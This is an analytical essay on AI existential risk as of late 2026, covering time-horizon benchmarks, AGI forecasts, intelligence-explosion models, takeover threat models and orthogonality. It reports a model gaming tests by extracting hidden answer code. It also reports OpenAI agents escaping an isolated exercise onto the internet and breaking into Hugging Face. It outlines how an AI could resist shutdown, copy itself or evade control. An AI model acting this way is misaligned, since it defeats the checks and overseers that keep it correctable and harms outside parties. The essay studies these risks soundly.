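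Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours, a standard working week, could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

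However, some doublings in task length add more difficulty than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. This does not explain the rise from five hours to forty, because tasks in that range do get harder as they get longer.

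### Judgement, reliability and physical work

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, which may make AI look more capable than it is. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research question is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

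METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it had rated every model a year earlier "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to show how fast the gap is closing.

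Evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published a second post under the same main title about where its agents' performance was still uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

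On METR's suite, the best models succeed about half the time at tasks ten or more times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% success. On their companies' own work, OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time at tasks about 16 minutes long, and Google's at tasks about 9 minutes long. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

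The gap is probably real, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while a company's work depends on unwritten knowledge and on other people. Its size is harder to judge, because some tasks inside a company may be impossible or badly explained, and human researchers would fail at those too. Without the human success rate on the same tasks, nobody can tell how far 46% is below human level.

Low reliability matters most in long projects. If an agent had an 80% chance of getting each of ten steps right and never noticed its mistakes, it would complete the project correctly only about 11% of the time. Human workers also make mistakes, but they often catch them.

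AI is also weaker at physical work. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill, so this result is only weak evidence about whether AI has reached human level in the usual sense. It is more relevant to whether AI could manage without people.

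### Whether today's systems are AGI

The verdict on the best models of late 2026 depends on which definition of AGI one applies to them.

| Definition of AGI | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks | GPT-5 already did so in 2025 | Yes |
| Can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | GPT-6 Astra matched people at learning new games, but games have fixed rules and clear goals | Unproven |
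| Beats 90% of professionals at nine tenths of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost (the LEAP panel) | Agents failed at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | Almost certainly no |

Success at many tasks is also not enough for a full score on Hendrycks's test. A model that scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, could not score above 90 out of 100, however well it did on everything else.

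People who say that AGI has arrived, as Chen and Belkin did in February and Huang did in March, have a stronger case now than they did then. No human is good at everything, and nobody would deny general intelligence to a mathematician who could not design an AI evaluation, so it seems unfair to demand that a machine have no weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 results have also weakened the old objection that AI only does well at things it has seen in training.

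The other side can answer that AI's weaknesses are unusual. Today's models may prove a famous conjecture and still be unable to take over a job that a person capable of such a proof could normally learn in a few months. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim that it is AGI.

This second argument seems better for anyone interested in risk. General intelligence matters in takeover scenarios because the AI must handle whatever comes up, including situations it wasn't trained for. By that standard, AI in December 2026 is superhuman in some fields and close to human level in many others, but it can't yet substitute for a skilled person in every field.

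### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts for AGI range from the next year or so to the middle of the century.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What counts as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90% of professionals in every desk job, at limited cost | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2033 (even chance) |
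| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", with the cognitive abilities of a typical person | 65% before 2028 |

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the panel's eighth round. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

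Hassabis and Legg co-founded the company that is now Google DeepMind. The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's forecast in *'It's Soon'* (2026), and Digg reported Legg's in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both have an interest in human-level AI seeming close, but they also see models before the public does.

Definitions explain part of the difference. Under LEAP's definition, a single profession that proves hard for AI could delay AGI for years, and the AI must also be on sale at a reasonable price. Legg's definition requires much less. But Hassabis also sets a high standard, and he still expects AGI within three years. He has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which most professionals could not do.

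The survey's date also matters, because LEAP's panellists answered when no model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and four months before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Some of their short-term forecasts quickly became outdated. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and METR announced one of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Naam's reconstruction from other benchmark scores puts it at 26.7 hours in September 2026. If that is roughly right, the horizon reached eight hours more than three years early.

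Good forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought these figures were much too low.

Surprises like these may not bring AGI forecasts forward by decades, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept their definition fixed and moved their dates earlier by only about a year and a half between January and April. LEAP asked its experts twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and their average rating rose by only 0.2 of a level.

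Lifland and LEAP made their forecasts within a few weeks of each other and used similarly demanding definitions, but the dates they forecast are about seventeen years apart. Most of that gap must come from a real disagreement about how quickly success at checkable tasks will carry over to everything else. As a rough guess, this disagreement accounts for more than a decade of the difference between LEAP and the optimists at Google DeepMind, and definitions and survey dates each account for a few years.

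### Whether current methods will be enough

Sceptics about AGI have often cited a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in early 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of the AAAI respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

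That was a reasonable view when the best model had a time horizon of under an hour, but the survey is now mainly a record of what researchers believed before the results of 2026. Companies have also used reinforcement learning as well as enlarging the models of 2024, and it produced much of the progress in mathematics and programming. People can therefore argue over whether this progress came from scaling "current" approaches or from new ones.

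Basic training also continues to bring improvement. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict the next piece of a text, and they measure its errors with a number called log-perplexity, which falls as the predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models. From 2022 to early 2026 the number fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this only on its own computer code, and better prediction need not bring better judgement. Still, one would expect the fall to slow if the method were reaching its limits.

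The 76% could still be right if judgement and learning on the job require some new idea. But anyone who believes this now needs to explain why methods that have overcome so many other supposed barriers will fail to produce those abilities.

### What this means for the four views

MIRI, whose main fear is superintelligence, predicted that AI would pass quickly through the human range, as it did in Go. AI has followed the same pattern in mathematics. It went from solving 5% of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them in fourteen months, and was soon proving things that no human could. But computers can check results in both mathematics and Go, and METR's judgement tasks give no sign that AI will improve as fast at strategy and persuasion.

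The results support the view that human-level AI would be enough to pose an existential risk more than the view that the risk depends on superintelligence. AI now beats the best humans at some mathematics, which meets Carlsmith's standard for advanced capability, so his 65% estimate for feasibility by 2070 looks too low. The human-level view is weakest on reliability, because a takeover by millions of AI workers would be a very long project in which many mistakes could expose them.

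AI's uneven abilities also support the view that weaker AI could be dangerous. GPT-6 Astra falls short of the stricter definitions of AGI, yet OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A model can help a criminal break into computers without being able to choose good research questions.

Among the sceptics' positions, the prediction that current methods would stall well short of human experts has weakened the most. Brock's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity looks stronger than before, because a single scale cannot describe a system that solves century-old problems but fails at routine office work. Narayanan and Kapoor's position has weakened less, because it never depended on slow gains in capability and it fits the low success rates inside OpenAI and Google. But they accept that strong AGI within a decade would undo their account, and the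 evidence of 2026 makes that considerably more likely than it seemed when they wrote.

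## Would greater intelligence bring decisive power?

Most takeover scenarios depend on two steps that no benchmark tests directly. First, AI that can do what skilled people do has to become, or build, something far more capable. Second, that greater ability has to give the AI control over people and the physical world. Someone can accept one step and doubt the other. AI might improve explosively but still need people to run its power stations. It might also improve slowly and gain control because people give it that control.

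### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people could, because designing machines is one of those activities. Its successor could do the same, and in the resulting "intelligence explosion" the "intelligence of man would be left far behind".

The argument has a gap, because the gains from one machine to the next might shrink. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the one before, the machines would level off about 21% above the starting point.

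The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in 2010. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) calls his work the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a 10% gain would always make possible another gain of at least 10%, and the gains would not shrink. As evidence, he pointed out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

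Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. The reply is convincing, because a claim about every step of a long process needs evidence about how returns change along the way. Economists have since tried to provide that evidence.

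### How the feedback loop works

The economic models mostly concern software, meaning developers' methods and data rather than their chips. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can use a better AI in its own research almost immediately. Researchers therefore usually hold the number of chips fixed in these models and examine whether better software alone could keep speeding up progress.

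Suppose AI does all the research. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, so twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. A number called r describes how well research pays off:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)<sup>r</sup>

Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Doubling efficiency once therefore requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much work as the last. But there are also twice as many researchers to do the work, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

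If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes about 11% less time. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work and takes about 19% longer. The table shows how quickly these differences add up if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
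| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

If r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until it meets some limit. At an r of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a more cautious version of this model. They assume that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, and that a fixed supply of computing power for experiments limits their progress. The threshold for r is still 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually on either side of it. With their median assumptions, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 5% more when r is 0.8.

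These models describe growth in the AI workforce more directly than growth in intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result a "labour explosion" and points out that AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, so the models may understate what is possible. The models also assume that AI can already do the research, a capability that evidence from 2026 has not yet established.

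### Estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision, and Eth and Davidson (2025) drew on several fields of computing.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
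| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below it. These estimates are sensitive to their assumptions, as the adjustments behind Davidson and Houlden's figure show. They began with 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They then raised it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would not have larger computers to invent new methods for, and to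 1.2 because returns would probably have worsened by 2030. Without the doubling, the same steps would end at about 0.6.

Tadepalli estimates that each year the same chips could do about 2.5 times as much AI work as the year before, while the research staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore grew slightly faster than research effort. But the annual efficiency gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold, and this range is the largest source of doubt about whether an explosion is possible.

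Tadepalli also argues that greater efficiency isn't enough for an explosion. In the standard models, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is implausible, because some tasks are beyond all of the students. An explosion therefore requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly as well as become more efficient. If only efficiency improved, progress would be limited by how fast people did their share of the work. If AI only learned new tasks, a fixed amount of computing power would have to cover more and more of them.

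Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to measure the spread to new tasks and found that it was probably fast enough, with a return of 3.45, above the threshold of 1. When he or she drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make one more likely.

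*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), suggests that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks. The 22 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, consider the evidence preliminary but think it favours taking an explosion seriously. That seems a fair reading, since the estimates leave little basis for confidence that r is below 1, though they do not show that it is above 1.

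### How fast and how far progress could go

An intelligence explosion could greatly speed up AI progress and still have limits. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would at first improve about 8 times as fast as it recently had, with a plausible range of 2 to 32. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They consider 30 years of progress in one year unlikely without a new paradigm.

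Progress could be very fast even if r were below 1, because the initial speed-up matters so much. Software efficiency has recently doubled about every three months. If it improved 8 times as fast, the first doubling would take 11 days. With r fixed at 0.8 and the other parameters at their median values, three years of overall progress would take about 17 months. Proving that r is below 1 would rule out a runaway process, but progress could still, for a time, be too fast for most governments to follow.

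Ord points out that these models treat improvement as continuous, whereas a company has to design, train and test each new AI before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. In an early model by Ray Solomonoff, the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, so an infinite number fit into four years. If every generation takes at least a month, for example, at most twelve fit into a year, and growth cannot become infinite however large each improvement is.

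Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Companies can sometimes avoid this delay by improving an existing model, but nobody knows how far such improvements can go. Ord thinks the most likely pattern is accelerating growth as AI replaces slow human work, then steady but very fast growth, and finally a plateau. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or available training data could cause the plateau well below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. A plateau would make an intelligence explosion less extreme but not safe, because AI could become dangerous without infinite growth.

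### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers had in mind a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad doubts that growth in intelligence would last long enough to produce one. Thorstad thinks the claim that it would is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Drug companies went from more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, to fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The reply is that r already includes this effect. Chips kept improving because companies put far more people and money into research, and AI that improved itself would also enlarge its own workforce. Diminishing returns would stop an intelligence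 explosion only if they outpaced that growth, so the objection depends on the value of r.

Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. If developers could speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process would become at most ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which an explosion can still happen if automation spreads quickly enough, because the slow part keeps shrinking. That model includes hardware as well as software, though, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation longest. Even with a permanent bottleneck, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Thorstad's arithmetic is therefore a better argument against godlike machines than against AI rapidly reaching and surpassing human-level intelligence.

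Thorstad also argues that ability grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Ord points out that how slow this growth looks depends partly on the choice of scale. A chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so a player who gains 400 points every few years makes linear progress in rating but multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten each time. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. In practice, what matters is how much a given improvement helps with the next round of research, which the estimates of r are meant to measure directly.

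Extrapolation is still risky. A 1960 model fitted past population growth well and implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Davidson and Houlden accept this and assume that r falls to zero as software approaches its limits. They put those limits between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first AI to automate research, and admit that this estimate involves much guesswork.

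Thorstad's case against unlimited growth is strong, but AI could be dangerous without unlimited growth. If a few years of progress took place in one, AI could go from the level of good researchers to well beyond the best before people had learned to control the earlier systems.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies had begun to close this loop by 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Code is only part of research, so the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is more informative. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Google says its staff use AI, to differing degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas.

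If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate suggests that AI also speeds up work that people still direct, although more staff and computing power may explain part of the gain.

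The uneven record of OpenAI's agents suggests that the last tasks may also be the hardest. Chan and colleagues mention debugging problems that GPT-6 cannot solve but that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They conclude that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. The companies supplied most of this evidence themselves, and each measures something different, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close they are.

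### From intelligence to control

People who expect a superintelligence to gain decisive power often compare humans with chimpanzees, as Ord did. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is built from similar parts, so a modest difference in brains seems to have produced an overwhelming difference in power.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is weaker than it looks. For most of the past 300,000 years, humans had much the same brains as today but lived in small bands and had little control over the rest of nature. Their later power came from knowledge accumulated over many generations and from cooperation among large numbers of people. A person alone in a forest without tools would not dominate the chimpanzees there. Humans also build AI systems, supply the resources they need and can inspect some of their internal workings, while chimpanzees had no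 such control over humans. The comparison is only a single case, like Chalmers's example of Turing.

But AI would not have to repeat that long history. During training, it learns much of what humans have written, and its copies can share what they discover. The comparison therefore gives some reason to think that better minds bring more power, but little evidence of how quickly they would gain it or whether they would defeat opponents who already have armies and control the electricity supply.

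Intelligence alone cannot overcome every obstacle. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would struggle to predict chaotic systems and could lose an unbalanced game. A perfect chess player who started without a queen might still lose to a good player. Chan and colleagues add that new technology needs materials, supply chains and sometimes official approval, so even AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technological progress very much.

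These limits affect attack and defence differently. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computing, experiments take few resources and actions take effect immediately. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation, communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. The agents did not need to manufacture anything or get help from people. A takeover would probably begin with what AI can do through a network, and would become much harder once it required physical work.

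Military power is a good test of what greater intelligence can achieve, because nuclear states have spent decades making their weapons hard to destroy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), reviews the fear that a superintelligence could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Others think spies would soon steal any advantage. If these sceptics are right, a decisive strategic advantage would be much harder to get than a large technical lead.

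But an explosion would make such a lead more valuable. If progress were ten times faster than it is now, a company or country three months ahead of its rival would have a lead worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivals might go to war over this prospect even if it was an illusion, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

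The need for human cooperation may be the greatest obstacle to an AI seeking control, and also the easiest to get around. The AI would need people to build and repair things until robots could do so, but it could pay them, deceive them or work through a government that wanted its help. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat an AI's capability, its access to the outside world and its ability to keep operating as separate conditions for catastrophe. People can limit the AI's access and its ability to keep operating, at least while they still decide which systems AI may use.

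### RAND's study of extinction

Killing everyone would be much harder than gaining power. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, of the American research institute RAND, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They asked whether nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate could wipe out a species as numerous, widespread and adaptable as humans.

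RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found that human extinction would be extremely difficult for an AI to bring about, but could not rule it out. The AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and either persuade people to help or hide its actions from them for long enough. It would also have to keep running without human maintenance.

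This supports the sceptics' view that extinction is not an easy by-product of high intelligence. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could invent dangers nobody has imagined, the case MIRI worries about most. It also doesn't settle the wider question of existential risk, because permanent disempowerment would not require an AI to find and kill the last survivors.

### Points at which people could intervene

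The conditions RAND's researchers identified also look like opportunities to stop an AI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument from several critics that if people can intervene at any of these points, they can prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out, and then turn it off. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues proposed, such as the full automation of industry, are part of the same argument.

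Swoboda and colleagues think the later opportunities are unreliable. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, break into military networks instead of waiting for permission, and store copies of itself in many places. It might also become so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. This is plausible, but the argument partly assumes its conclusion. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at hacking and persuasion, but that does not guarantee it would succeed against every system and every person.

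They are more confident that intervention would work before anyone builds a superintelligence, but people would still have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

Having many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI helps most if people's failures at each are unrelated. If people had an independent 50% chance of stopping it at each of five points, it would get past all five only about 3% of the time. But a single cause could make people fail at every point. A race between states could make each government unwilling to stop it, or the AI could hide its goals well enough that nobody saw a reason to. The five points would then offer little more protection than one.

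Faster progress also makes each opportunity to intervene less useful. A law that takes a parliament a year to pass will be a year out of date when it takes effect if AI progresses at its present pace, and the equivalent of ten years out of date if AI progresses ten times as fast. The argument from points of intervention is therefore convincing if progress is slow or depends on building factories and robots. It is much weaker if AI can advance from human level to far beyond it inside a laboratory, where the public might not know that an opportunity had come.

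### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several proposals of 2026 aim to keep these opportunities open by slowing the feedback loop. In the open letter they signed in July, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), suggesting outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

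In Ord's terms, such a wait sets a minimum generation time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six generations a year, however intelligent the AI became. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, software would double in efficiency in 11 days just after full automation, so the wait would last as long as five to eight doublings at that speed. Researchers could use that time to look for hidden goals before a model could pass them on to its successor.

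The wait does not limit how much each generation improves. Four generations a year would match the recent pace of software progress if each model were twice as efficient as the last, but would bring a ten-thousandfold gain if each were ten times as efficient. The effect of the wait therefore depends largely on what counts as a "much stronger" model, and on whether companies could make many smaller improvements without triggering it.

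Tadepalli suggests limiting gains in efficiency instead, since efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. In the model, cutting the return on efficiency research by about 6% would prevent a runaway explosion on the central estimate, but the cut would have to be about 60% at the top of the plausible range. A regulator would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth, and most of the relevant data is available only to the companies. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast efficiency improves and how companies divide their computing power between experiments and AI researchers.

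The value of such measures depends on both links. If r is well below 1 and bottlenecks are severe, progress will slow without any rule, and a compulsory wait will mostly delay useful products. If superintelligence could arrive quickly but would need years of experiments and construction to gain power, governments would have time to react after it appeared, though they would be relying on those physical obstacles. The case for pacing is strongest if improvement could be fast and control could soon follow. The evidence for fast improvement is now considerably better than the evidence for quick control, but a wait of two or three months would do little harm compared with being wrong about either.

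Waiting would be a greater disadvantage if only one side did it. A company that paused for 90 days while a rival progressed at ten times today's pace would fall behind by what now takes two and a half years. That gives every competitor a strong reason to break the rule when it matters most, which is why the July letter called for an international effort rather than a promise from each company.

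## Would capable AI turn against people?

An AI powerful enough to defeat humanity would be a danger only if it had a reason to oppose people. The argument that it would have one rests mainly on two philosophical claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. By late 2026 there was also evidence from real AI systems that had ignored limits, weakened their own monitoring or broken into other people's computers. Greater capability gives an AI more ways to act on bad goals and can make those goals harder to detect, though it doesn't necessarily make the goals worse.

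### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. This was his answer to people who sometimes hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong, and so would not do it. In his best-known example, a superintelligence wants as many paperclips as possible and turns all matter into them, including people. It may understand human morality perfectly well and still not act on it, just as a confidence trickster understands what the victims hope for and uses that understanding to rob them.

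Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. For instance, a system cannot pursue a goal it is too simple to represent, so a thermostat cannot have curing cancer as a goal. Above that minimum, an AI of any ability could have goals that conflict with human ones.

The orthogonality thesis shows only that bad goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. That criticism is fair, because knowing what is possible isn't enough to predict what will happen. A printing press can print almost any text, but nobody could use that fact to predict next year's novels. The thesis removes one reason for thinking that AI will be safe, but estimating how likely bad goals are requires looking at how developers train AI and how the trained systems behave.

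### Two senses of "intelligence"

Writing in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument for existential risk works only by switching between two meanings of "intelligence". They reduce the argument to two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. The orthogonality thesis is true, so an AI's intelligence places no limit on the goals it can have.

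Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise relies on general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to consider a problem in a wider context and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. They find the second premise plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. The paperclip maximiser, for example, is supposed to understand the world well enough to outwit every government, yet never conclude that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. If "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, they argue, at least one premise is false. They still accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

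One reply is that an AI could reflect on its goals and still keep them. It would have to judge them, at least at first, by the standards it already had. Parents still love their children after learning that this love evolved because it helped spread genes. Reflection might change an AI with conflicting values, but it would not necessarily bring those values closer to human ones.

Another reply is that instrumental intelligence may be enough to escape human control, since hacking, strategy and weapons research all involve finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon could answer that a system confined to a narrow frame will miss things that people can exploit, just as a chess program's options do not include bribing its opponent. But a system can consider unusual means without questioning its end. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to ask whether the exercise their developers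 had set was worthwhile in order to go far outside it.

The argument for risk therefore survives the objection, although the word "superintelligence" can suggest a wisdom that the argument neither requires nor rules out.

### Instrumental convergence

Some of an AI's intermediate goals may be easier to predict than its final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. In an early version of this argument, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources. Bostrom's later list of shared subgoals includes survival, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving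 technology and acquiring resources. An AI with these subgoals could harm people because they were in its way, even if it didn't hate them.

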